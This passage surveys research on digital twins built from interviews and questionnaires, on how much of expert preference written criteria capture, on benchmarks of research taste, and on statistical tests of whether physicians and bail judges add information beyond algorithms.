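Later researchers tried to simulate individuals. Wang and colleagues had found that a model told to answer as a blind person or a non-binary person often answered as an outsider might imagine such a person would. A digital twin, a simulated respondent built from one real person's answers or interview, might help because the model works from what that person said.

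Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the best-known twins in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They recruited 1,052 American adults, each of whom talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer. The interviewer followed a script from an existing research project, starting with the person's life story and moving on to work, health, money, race and politics. It also improvised follow-up questions. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

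The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

To produce a twin's answers, a program gives a language model the whole interview transcript and up to four survey questions, with an instruction to answer "exactly as this person would". The researchers first used OpenAI's GPT-4o and have since repeated the work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. With the newer model, these are the results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey:

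| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The often-quoted figure of 85 per cent for these twins comes from the 2024 version of the study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is a percentage of people's own consistency. If someone gives the same answer to 80 questions out of 100 after two weeks, a twin that gets 68 of the 100 right scores 85 per cent. In the latest version, Park and colleagues left out 27 questions that the interview had more or less covered. On this scale, twins built from interviews score 83 per cent with GPT-4o and 88 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5.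 Adding the survey answers raises the Claude score to 92 per cent.

Such percentages make the twins look better than they are, because giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75 per cent. Their improvement over predictions from a list of traits is more informative. With the interview, the newer model closes almost half the gap between the accuracy of those predictions and that of the people themselves. With the interview and survey answers together, it closes about two-thirds. The model made this substantial gain without training on other participants' answers.

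The researchers checked where the gain came from for 200 participants. In their interviews, participants had stated the answers to about a tenth of the survey questions and implied the answers to another three-tenths. For example, one person mentioned being on disability benefits for 17 years, so a model could infer that they had no supervisor at work. The model could use this piece of lived experience because the person had put it into words.

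The interviews made the twins no better at predicting what people did in the games, where the twins acted too much like players trying to maximise their earnings. Interviews and survey answers together roughly halved several other faults that appear when a model has only a list of traits, such as answers that vary too little, but did not remove any of them.

### Twins from questionnaires

Interviews are hard to share because they are full of private details, so Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset, *Twin-2K-500*, from questionnaires. The 2,058 American participants answered 500 questions in three sessions over several weeks in early 2025. The questions covered their circumstances, personality, reasoning and attitudes to money. Participants also took part in classic experiments on errors of judgement and said whether they would buy 40 products at given prices. They repeated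 the experiments and the pricing task in a fourth session. Each participant spent nearly two and a half hours in all and earned $37.

A program turned each person's record into a long text listing every question, its options and the person's answer. It left out the experiments and the pricing task, which the researchers held back to test the twins. They then gave the text to a language model and asked it to answer the missing questions.

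The scoring gives partial credit. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 0.83. The twins averaged 71.7 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent for people repeating the tasks and 59.2 per cent for random guesses. The twins' average was therefore a little more than halfway from the score for guessing to the score for people repeating the tasks. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reported less encouraging results from a later test on 19 studies.

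Companies may not need to collect new data. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, made twins of 500 people from a German survey that has followed households for 41 years. They chose the survey because it resembles the records that firms already hold on their customers. The twins reached 78.8 per cent with similar scoring but different questions. The researchers also note that twins can be sorted into any groups afterwards, whereas a simulated "woman aged 30 to 44" cannot be broken down into individuals. Consent is harder to assume with old records. Park and colleagues told their participants that a model would imitate them and allowed them to withdraw for up to 25 years, but a shop's customers have usually not agreed to be imitated.

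### Had the model already seen the answers?

A model might predict survey answers well only because the results were in its training text. Park and colleagues can largely rule this out for individual answers, because they collected the answers themselves in 2024 and have not published the interviews. The model could still have learned how Americans tend to answer the General Social Survey, which publishes its results. But predicting the most common answer to each question in the 2022 survey for everybody would be right only 56.3 per cent of the time. A model given only a list of each person's traits should also benefit from knowing how groups such as conservatives or older women tend to answer, and it reached only 60.4 per cent.

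Argyle and colleagues had a simpler check, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019 and so could not include the results of the 2020 election. The model still matched people's votes best for that election. However, Donald Trump was a candidate in both 2016 and 2020, and most voters stayed with their party, so the election was a fairly easy test of whether the method works on new events.

The objection is stronger for published experiments. Park and colleagues used five, including one from a 2017 paper which reported that people were more willing to harm a stranger for money if the stranger was described in dehumanising terms. The real participants showed almost no such effect, and neither did twins built from interviews. Simulated respondents built from a list of traits did show it, and the model may have learned it from the paper. Memory is only one possible explanation, since simulated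 respondents in Park and colleagues' study generally exaggerated the effects of experiments.

Knowledge from training can also make a simulation less accurate. In one classic experiment in Twin-2K-500, people see a high or low number before guessing how many African countries belong to the United Nations, and their guesses shift towards that number. Almost 99 per cent of the digital twins gave the correct answer, 54, so the number they had seen made no difference. Because Toubia and colleagues put their data online, newer models may have trained on it, and a good result from such a model on the same questions would be weaker evidence than the original test.

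### What people use them for

Pilot testing is the least controversial use of simulated populations. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that the company PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. A language model writes a free-form comment on a product idea, and a program converts the comment into a rating by comparing its meaning with a set of reference statements. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products, the method ranked the ideas about 90 per cent as reliably as a repeat survey of real people would have. A company can use the ranking to decide which ideas to show to customers, whose responses may then correct mistakes in the ranking.

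Simulation also lets a company test an idea without revealing it. Key suggests that this would appeal to British ministers, whose budget plans often seem to leak so that the government can see how people react. Political campaigns already use the method. Prime Radiant, a British opinion research company, is developing a tool for a mayoral election that would suggest topics for canvassers to raise in each street.

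Gallup's trial is the most prominent by an established pollster. Gallup works with Simile, which was founded by several of the researchers behind the interview-based twins and raised $100 million in February 2026. From autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel gave long interviews. Gallup recruits this panel by random sampling, so it should resemble the public more closely than a group of volunteers does. Simile builds twins from the interviews and compares their answers with those of real panel members. Marlar and Ritter report that the results were close enough to justify more work, especially on questions near the topics of the interviews, but they give no figures.

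Gallup will not use simulated responses in its published estimates of public opinion or in place of real people in surveys that track opinion over time, and it promises never to present them as human responses. It sees a use for them in testing questionnaires, exploring new ideas and estimating the views of people who are hard to reach. It also plans to measure how quickly twins go out of date.

The case for simulating hard-to-reach people is mixed. A busy surgeon who has given one long interview need not give another each time a researcher has a new question, but somebody still has to get that first interview. In Park and colleagues' sample, 2.3 per cent of participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6 per cent, so their simulated twins under-represent the same people that ordinary polls miss. Researchers can instead simulate such people from a list of traits, but must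 then assume that people who never respond think like those whose words the model learned from. Pollsters make much the same assumption when they weight their results.

### A stand-in at the meeting

Some researchers want an AI agent not only to answer surveys but also to take a person's place in a group decision. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) uses records of discussions among British participants in groups of three to five. Everyone in a group wrote an opinion on the same political question, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. A language model acting as mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on. Everyone then criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it.

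The researchers trained agents to write the criticisms. An agent received the question, a person's opinion and the draft, and learned from the criticism the person had actually written. The training set contained 5,484 opinions and criticisms by 1,828 people. The researchers tested the agents on 462 other people and on new questions, so an agent could not succeed by remembering people from the training set.

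They argue that a good representative need not use the person's words, provided that the group ends up with an equally acceptable result. In simplified form, the measure for each person is

gap = | *Q*(statement using the person's own criticism) − *Q*(statement using the agent's) |

where *Q* is how strongly the person would agree with the final statement. A gap of zero means that the agent did as well for the person as the person would have done. With trained agents, the gap was small or absent even when they replaced the whole group. Untrained agents led to clearly worse statements.

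In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained agent made the same point. The smaller one wrote only that the draft "captures the nuances of the issue well", which would have dropped the participant's objection.

The measure has weaknesses. The researchers did not go back to the participants, so another model estimated *Q*. They say that human approval would be a better test. They also noticed that the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms, so an agent could misrepresent a person with unusual views without producing a gap. The models are also old, since the team first presented the work in 2023. Newer ones would probably imitate people better, but that would not give them standing to decide for anyone. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for testing ways of running a discussion before real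 people use them, and don't propose them as "substitutes for human accountability".

### Replace or supplement?

The strong claim is that simulated respondents can replace real ones. Aaru and Heartland Forward acted on it when they released a maternal health "poll" without questioning any real people. The best argument for the claim is that real polls are in a poor state. If only 6% of people respond, an accurate simulation might come closer to public opinion than the poll does. 50+1, which excludes simulated polls from its averages, accepts that very accurate simulations may be possible, perhaps soon, but objects that they would still predict what people think rather than measure it.

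Argyle and colleagues sometimes come close to the strong claim. They write that a model with enough fidelity could be useful "prior to or in the absence of human data", although most of their examples involve preparing for a human study.

Most other proponents claim only that simulation can supplement surveys. Park and colleagues say their findings do not establish that simulated observations "can, or should, replace human observations". Three of them founded Simile and a fourth owns shares in it, so this caution goes against their commercial interest. Gallup's caution is easier to explain, since it sells surveys of real people. James He, co-founder of the simulation company Artificial Societies, told Key that politicians should still talk to the people they represent. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist at Princeton, favours combining real and simulated respondents, and statisticians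 have developed methods for doing this.

The two claims need different evidence. For a pilot test, a simulation only has to be right often enough to save time, because a survey of real people will follow. To replace the survey, it has to be right about questions nobody has yet asked real people, including questions about events unlike any in its training text. Fintan Smith, a pollster who spoke to Key, doubts that a model could predict how voters would react if the party leaders dressed up as chickens and ran around Westminster hitting people. In practice, though, a simulation meant as a pilot can end up replacing the survey, because a client who likes the $300 result may decide not to pay for a survey as well.

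## How much of expert judgement can be written down?

Those who doubt that a machine can replace an expert and those who expect it to disagree first about how much of the expert's judgement can be put into words. The answer matters to developers because many now train models against written criteria. A grader can use a list of criteria to train the next model if the list covers nearly everything that makes a story gripping or a research plan promising. But if it leaves a lot out, the model will learn to satisfy the list and may neglect the rest.

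Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured how much such lists leave out in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. Their dataset holds 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgements, divided into 42 tasks. In one task, a model predicts from a paper's text whether it won a prize. In another, it predicts whether a news site put a story on its homepage. The researchers used decisions that people had already made instead of asking for opinions, on the grounds that newcomers to a field also learn its standards by seeing what succeeds.

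Many of these judgements do not come from experts. About 16 million are individual decisions, reviews or votes. The rest are totals of votes, likes and other reactions, including 219 million reactions to news organisations' tweets. The decisions are of three types: verdicts by gatekeepers, such as a patent examiner granting or refusing an application; selections by experts, such as a jury picking the best papers; and the votes or attention of a whole community, such as upvotes for a joke or citations of a paper.

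### Three models and two gaps

For each task, the researchers compared three models. The first uses only programs run on the text. For a proposed software change, such a program might count the tests that the change breaks. The second model adds criteria in ordinary language, such as whether the author's message explains what changed and why. A language model scores the text on each criterion, and the second model learns from past decisions how to combine the scores. The third, called the full model, learns directly from the texts and people's decisions about them, with the criterion scores as an extra input.

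The researchers scored each model by its AUC (area under the curve). Take at random one text that people chose and one that they passed over. The AUC is the probability that the model rates the chosen one higher, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Two subtractions then give the gaps:

verifiability gap = AUC(programs and criteria) − AUC(programs alone)

articulability gap = AUC(full model) − AUC(programs and criteria)

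The verifiability gap is the part of a preference that someone can describe but no program can check. On a website for mathematics questions, programs that check correctness scored no higher than 0.55 at predicting which answers people accepted. Written criteria, such as whether the argument is brief and clear, scored 0.65 or 0.66.

The articulability gap is the part that a model can learn from examples but not from any criteria found so far. One of the tasks comes from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where members write short stories in response to a suggested idea and readers vote on them. With eight criteria, the second model predicted the popular stories with an AUC of 0.607, and with 144 it reached 0.665. The criteria were quite subtle. They included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, and a rhythm that holds up when someone reads the story aloud. The full model still did much better,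 at 0.792, which makes the gap 0.127. To compare tasks, the researchers express what the criteria achieve as a share of what the full model achieves, counting both from the level of guessing:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57 per cent

The other 43 per cent is the gap for this task. Both figures are shares of what the full model could predict, and they leave out much of what goes into a reader's vote. Some of that is chance or personal taste, but some may be shared preference that the full model didn't learn. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, was fairly small, and a stronger one might learn more and so widen the gap.

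### Criteria nobody has found yet

A gap like this could simply mean that the researchers stopped looking too soon. They drew on 53,413 criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and used four automatic methods to propose more. In one method, they showed a language model some successful and unsuccessful texts and asked what distinguished them. They then showed the model the texts its criteria had misclassified and asked again.

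To estimate what they had missed, they borrowed a technique from ecology called capture-recapture. A biologist nets some fish, marks them and puts them back. If most of the fish in the next catch are unmarked, there must be many more in the lake. Here each catch is a round of proposed criteria. Let *μ* be the fraction of the latest round's proposals that nobody had proposed before, and *G* the improvement in AUC that the round brought. The estimate for everything still undiscovered is

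*G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*)

which is what all further rounds would add if each added *μ* times as much as the one before. If a round raised the AUC by 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, for example, endless further searching would add about 0.001. For the forum stories, the researchers put the ceiling for written criteria at 0.668, barely above the 0.665 they had already reached.

The method assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. As a check, the researchers compared the estimate at each of 30 earlier points in their searches with the gains that followed. The gains never exceeded the estimate.

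But the estimate covers only criteria that this kind of search could find. No specialist wrote a list for the study, and the researchers accept that a specialist's list might capture more. Militello got her list of bowel signs by taking nurses through particular cases, whereas this study asked a language model to compare texts. Spangher and colleagues suggest interviews like hers for future work.

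They also checked whether the criteria were good but badly used. Improving the wording as much as possible added at most 0.05 to the AUC, and they estimated that an ideal language-model judge would add at most 0.031. More complex ways of combining the scores made no difference.

### Cues that have nothing to do with quality

The full model might also be ahead because it uses features that merely correlate with success, like the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark. For instance, if horror ideas attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes, a model may rate stories higher for containing the word "I".

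The researchers looked for features that carried information from outside the text, such as the time of posting, and for features that predicted success only because they were correlated with something else. They also asked a language model which features were irrelevant to quality. To test the procedure, they planted a false cue by adding a footnote mark to 55 per cent of the successful jokes and 15 per cent of the others, and the procedure found it. They then removed the cues' influence by deleting signatures and web addresses, comparing texts of similar length, or subtracting from a model's score the part that the cues could predict.

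For the forum stories, this lowered the full model's AUC from 0.79 towards a limit of 0.73. Spangher and colleagues put the full model's advantage over written criteria at 34 to 43 per cent of the predictable preference. If the limit of 0.73 is used instead, the advantage over the 0.668 ceiling for written criteria is 0.062, or 27 per cent. So a gap remains, but its size depends a good deal on which cues count as irrelevant. Length and genre are hard to classify, since readers may really prefer longer stories, or horror.

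### Results by field

The researchers found gaps in every field. These are some of the shares that programs and written criteria together captured:

| What the model had to predict | Share of the full model's success |
|---|---|
| Decisions about code, across tasks | 72–92% |
| Decisions about mathematics, across tasks | 74–92% |
| Upvotes for jokes | about 85% |
| Prizes for academic papers | 64% |
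| Acceptance of academic papers | 61% |
| Citations of academic papers | 58% |
| Upvotes for forum stories | 57% |

Coding, mathematics, journalism and law each scored 85 per cent or more as whole fields. The gaps in coding and mathematics are notable because developers often train models in those fields with automatic checks alone. Programs without written criteria captured between 13 and 80 per cent of the predictable preference, depending on the task.

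Spangher and colleagues call humour highly articulable and note in a footnote that jokes can be explained, but they also group it with fiction and peer review as fields in which criteria capture "only" 61 to 85 per cent. The two descriptions are consistent because humour is near the top of that range, while fiction and peer review are near the bottom. Programs capture only 34 per cent of what the criteria capture for humour, the lowest figure of the seven fields. A critic can say that a joke depends on misdirection, but it is hard to write a program that recognises when the misdirection works.

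The two strongest criteria for jokes were misdirection followed by a reveal, and how likely people would be to share the joke. Most people would find the second hard to judge, but the researchers think a language model can do it because its training text contains so much about what people share. A criterion therefore counts as articulable in this study if a language model can apply it, even when the words alone would not help a beginner. By the same test, the nurses' sign "look of the baby" would be articulable to any reader who already knew the look. If Polanyi was right that written knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, then even the 85 per cent for jokes depends on unwritten knowledge that the grader picked up in training.

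Gaps also tend to be wider when more people take part in a decision. Across 28 tasks, the correlation between the number of judges and the size of the gap was 0.46. Experts' selections were the easiest to capture in criteria and community votes the hardest. In fiction, for example, the researchers found no gap for best-of lists chosen by experts. The pattern fits Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which people pick up only by taking part in a community. It could also arise because a prize jury may have to follow written rules and defend its choice, while readers don't have to justify an upvote. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test Collins's explanation directly.

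### What happens when a model selects by the list

A gap matters in practice if it changes what a model selects. The researchers took groups of texts from which people had chosen one, such as several answers to the same question, and had the full model and the criteria-based model each select one. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model matched people's choice more often. When the two models selected different papers as the one that would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria-based model. When they selected different forum stories, it was right 1.5 times as often.

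They then generated new texts with language models and ranked them with both the full model and the criteria-based one. The text ranked highest by the full model stood on average at about the 70th percentile of the criteria-based ranking, whereas the text ranked highest by the criteria-based model stood at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. For a story about a necromancer, the text ranked highest by the criteria-based model was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had top marks for escalation and payoff, but none for voice. The one ranked highest by the full model was a first-person account with no dialogue, which had top marks for voice but none for escalation or payoff.

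Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. They expect a model trained on stated criteria to lose some of the unstated preference, and a model trained on the full range of preferences to keep most of what the criteria measure. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because they ranked finished texts without training a model on either set of preferences, and no readers judged the new texts. The asymmetry also comes partly from the design, since the full model receives the criterion scores as input while the other model has no access to what the criteria miss.

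### Evidence for both sides

Critics of AI can cite this study as evidence that even a very long list of criteria leaves out part of what people value, including in mathematics and coding. Ryle would have expected this, since his chess player knew every maxim and still played badly. The finding counts against replacing reviewers or editors with a model trained only on written criteria.

But the researchers could measure the articulability gap only because a machine had learned what the criteria left out. The gap therefore supports the view that training on examples can pass on judgement nobody has put into words, and is poor evidence that some knowledge is beyond machines. The study did not compare the full model with skilled people doing the same tasks, which would be necessary to find out what the model still lacks.

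Spangher and colleagues use the word "gaps" because they have only ruled out other explanations, and have not shown that the gaps consist of tacit knowledge as a person has it. They also can't separate bodily skill from know-how that belongs to a community. Two people who read the texts with the widest gaps often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea, but struggled to describe these qualities further. The data are also limited, because citations measure attention as well as merit, and whether a project accepts a piece of code depends on its maintainers' priorities. The researchers recommend leaving a judgement with people where no training method captures it, though they call this advice speculative.

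### Choosing between research plans

Peer review has some of the widest gaps, which is a problem for plans to have AI research its own safety. Developers may want this if AI research speeds up beyond what human safety researchers can match. Somebody would then have to decide which of many proposals should get time and computing power. A poor choice could commit a laboratory to months of competent work on the wrong problem, and an overseer who checked only the experiments would not notice. Automatic checks offer little help, because many proposals concern the risks of systems that do not exist yet.

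*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such choices. Claude Opus 4.6 read 93 proposals that people had written for a research programme at Anthropic and worked out a question that each might answer. It then wrote new proposals in response to these questions and some others. Four experienced AI safety researchers scored each set of new proposals from 1 to 5, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

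Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent afterwards for judgements in which they were strongly confident. Some had disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice in 77 per cent of these pairs. In the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

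Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with people from the other discussion, so partners giving way to each other does not fully explain the rise in agreement. Spangher and colleagues cite a similar result for food-safety inspectors, who disagreed 60 per cent of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

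The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. Guessing would score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 19 tests out of 20, and almost all the models scored within that range. Even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from luck, especially as it was the best of many. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal addressed it. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with people.

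Models that are good at other work do not seem to have this kind of judgement as a result. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agentic work, but both scored near chance on *TASTE*. However, the test has only 92 pairs, too few to rank models reliably.

The comparison somewhat favours the researchers. They had discussed the proposals, and the test kept only the choices they felt confident about, whereas each model judged alone. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to useful results. Research also gives slow and unclear feedback, and Kahneman and Klein trust expert intuition least under those conditions. A low score on *TASTE* therefore means that a model does not share experienced researchers' preferences, which could be mistaken.

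Another benchmark, *IdeaTaste* (2026), gave language-model agents the literature of four areas of computing up to the end of 2025 and compared the more than 90,000 proposals they wrote with the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The agents fell well short of matching the communities' choices, though they were better at identifying research directions than the concrete approaches people used. One possible reason is that papers state their direction but seldom report the approaches that failed. A mismatch isn't always a fault, however, since an idea that no human group pursued in 2026 might have been better than the ones they did.

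## Do experts know things that the algorithm's data leave out?

When Spangher and colleagues tested how well models predict people's preferences, the models had the same stories and papers as the readers and reviewers. An emergency doctor, however, has information that a hospital's risk score leaves out, because the doctor can look at the patient and ask questions. Critics of automation often cite this advantage, but Meehl and his successors found that experts with extra information often predict no better than a formula without it. Researchers therefore need a way to tell whether experts use the extra information at all.

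### Why comparing accuracy does not answer the question

The obvious approach is to see who predicts better. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, use a small model to explain why this can mislead. Suppose that an outcome *Y* depends on two things and some luck:

*Y* = *X* + *U* + noise

Here *X* stands for what is in the data and *U* for something that only the expert can observe. In a hospital, *Y* might be how ill a patient becomes, *X* the test results and *U* a medicine that the patient mentions in conversation. The algorithm has only *X*, and its best prediction is *X* itself, because *U* is as likely to be negative as positive. The expert observes both but uses them crudely, noting only whether each is above or below zero, and is also inconsistent:

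expert's prediction = sign(*X*) + sign(*U*) + noise

where sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one.

Alur and colleagues let *X* vary evenly between −2 and 2 and *U* between −1 and 1, and gave each noise term a variance of 1. The algorithm's average squared error is then 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Even after the most favourable rescaling, the expert's error is 1.92. A hospital judging on accuracy alone would dismiss this expert, even though the expert's predictions carry information about *U* that no algorithm can extract from *X*.

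A second expert ignores *U* and predicts sign(*X*) + noise. The first expert's error of 2.67 consists of 1/3 from treating *X* crudely, 1/3 from treating *U* crudely, and 1 from each noise term. The second expert's error is also 2.67, because leaving *U* out adds the same 1/3 as treating it crudely. The two experts are equally inaccurate, but only the first has anything to add to the algorithm.

### The swap test

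Alur and colleagues therefore ask whether an expert can tell apart cases that look the same in the data. They start from the assumption that the expert can't, which is their null hypothesis:

given *X*, the expert's prediction is independent of *Y*

In the hospital, this would mean that knowing which patients worried the doctor does not improve predictions of who will fall ill when the recorded data are already available. The hypothesis is true if the doctor uses only the recorded data, or if the doctor's other impressions are unrelated to the outcome.

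To test it, the researchers look for pairs of cases with identical data. Suppose that two patients have the same test results. The doctor admits one, who turns out to need treatment, and sends home the other, who recovers. Under the null hypothesis, the doctor was just as likely to have made these two decisions the other way round. Write *x* for the shared data, *y*₁ and *y*₂ for the outcomes, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ for the decisions. The probability of this combination, given the data, is

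P(*y*₁ | *x*) × P(*d*₁ | *x*) × P(*y*₂ | *x*) × P(*d*₂ | *x*)

Swapping *d*₁ and *d*₂ only changes the order of the factors, so the probability stays the same. If swapping makes the decisions worse in one pair after another, the null hypothesis becomes hard to believe.

Here are five invented pairs. A mistake is admitting someone who recovers without treatment or sending home someone who needs it.

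| Pair | First patient | Second patient | Mistakes before swap | Mistakes after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Admitted, needed treatment | Sent home, recovered | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | Sent home, recovered | Admitted, needed treatment | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Admitted, needed treatment | Admitted, recovered | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Admitted, recovered | Sent home, recovered | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Admitted, recovered | Sent home, needed treatment | 2 | 0 |

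Pairs 3 and 4 are uninformative because the two patients in each pair had the same decision or the same outcome. In the other three, the doctor chose correctly twice and wrongly once. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well half the time, so these pairs are no evidence that the doctor had extra information. If the doctor had chosen correctly in all of ten informative pairs, someone tossing a coin would match that only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

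When predictions are numbers rather than yes-or-no decisions, a computer swaps the two predictions in each pair with probability one half and repeats this to make perhaps 1,000 shuffled datasets. It then counts how often the shuffled predictions are at least as accurate as the real ones. In 100 simulated datasets with the crude expert described above, the test detected the expert's use of *U* 94 times. When Alur and colleagues added *U* to the recorded data, so that the expert no longer had an advantage, the test gave a false alarm three times.

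The test depends on close matching, because if two paired patients differ slightly in their recorded data, the doctor may be responding to that difference. In one simulation, the expert had no extra information, but the test wrongly detected expertise every time when the researchers paired all 500 cases, including poorly matched ones.

### Patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 people who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. An emergency physician decided whether to admit each patient. Hospitals use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to help with this decision. It runs from 0 to 23 and depends on nine facts: two blood-test results, blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, liver disease or black stools, or fainted with the bleeding. Guidelines say that patients who score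 0 or 1 can safely go home.

The researchers counted patients as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned with bleeding within 30 days. About 42 per cent of patients met this definition. The table compares the physicians' decisions with simple rules based on the score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Share admitted among those who needed it | Share sent home among those who did not |
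|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Physicians were right only 55 per cent of the time, because they admitted many patients as a precaution. But overall accuracy is a poor guide, since the rule with the most correct decisions would have sent home 27 per cent of the patients who needed care. It is fairer to compare the physicians with the rule of admitting everyone who scores above 1, which would have caught almost as many of the serious cases while admitting fewer people. By that standard, the score was about as good as the physicians and arguably better.

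The researchers then matched 500 pairs of patients, each pair identical on all nine facts. Swapping the physicians' decisions within each pair made the decisions worse in 21 pairs, better in 2, and neither in the rest. If the physicians had been guessing within each pair, a result at least this favourable to them would occur about once in 30,000 attempts. Across all 1,808 possible pairs, some of them imperfectly matched, swapping made the decisions worse in 66 and better in 4.

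So the physicians knew something that was not in the nine facts. The result is less informative about how much they knew, because only 23 of the 500 pairs could count for or against them. Physicians admitted most patients, so they usually made the same decision for both patients in a pair.

The way the study recorded outcomes may also make the doctors' decisions look better than they were. The study counted admitted patients who had a procedure as needing admission. A similar patient who was sent home might have stopped bleeding without help or gone to a hospital outside the system, and would then have counted as not needing admission. Alur and colleagues think this problem is limited, because a different specialist usually decided on the procedure and the researchers could observe most patients who came back.

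### A missing fact or a trained eye?

The physicians may have known whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The Glasgow-Blatchford score leaves this out, and the hospital may have no record of it for someone who rarely sees a doctor, but the patient can tell the physician. A program that asked about medicines could use this information too. Physicians may also have responded to something harder to state, such as how ill a patient looked. In the model, *U* covers both kinds of information, and the swap test can't separate them.

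The test rules out one kind of tacit knowledge, skill in weighing the recorded facts, as the explanation. Suppose a physician has an excellent unspoken sense of how blood pressure and pulse combine to indicate danger. Two patients with identical readings would give the physician the same impression, so this skill would not help the physician choose between them. To pass the test, the physician must use something about the patients beyond the nine recorded facts. Skill in weighing those facts would have to show up as greater accuracy instead.

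The later paper *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an expert adds anything to the best model a hospital could realistically use, such as a small decision tree. The expert might know a fact that is missing from the data or follow a rule too complex for such a tree. In the bleeding data, physicians' judgements added something to every tree with up to three levels of questions. Either contribution would be useful to a hospital that can run only simple models. The missing facts matter more to whether a machine could replace the physician, because a better model might learn the complex rule.

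The same paper shows why it is hard to say when to consult the physician. Even with only nine facts per patient, 2,893 of the patients fell into 669 groups within which everyone had identical data, and most groups contained just a handful of people. Researchers could establish that physicians' judgement helped on average, but had too few patients in each group to identify where it helped most. Grouping patients by their total score was more practical. At most scores, including those just above and below the recommended threshold for admission, physicians could still tell higher-risk from lower-risk patients.

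### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Extra information helps only if people use it well, and most of the bail judges studied in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) did not. A bail judge decides whether someone charged with a crime waits for trial at home or in jail. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime.

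An algorithm estimated these risks from facts such as the defendant's age, criminal record and pending charges, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override its recommendations, and did so in 12 per cent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention, or 18 per cent overall.

A judge who overrides the algorithm may accept its estimate of the risk but be less willing to take a chance. To allow for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they compared the judge's decisions with releasing the 80 per cent who had the lowest risk scores.

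Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if they had been free, but the economists could estimate it because the rota assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift and period. Some judges released nearly everyone below a certain risk score. Their defendants were similar to other judges' defendants, so how the released defendants behaved shows roughly what everyone below that score would have done. Where no judge released everyone, the economists extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent.

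They estimate that misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69 per cent did worse than random selection would have, although the second estimate has a wide margin of error. The misconduct rate was 15.9 per cent among the defendants judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if every defendant had been released. The judges therefore seem to have detained people who were on average less risky than those they released. Bail also fails one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, because a judge never learns what a detained person would have done.

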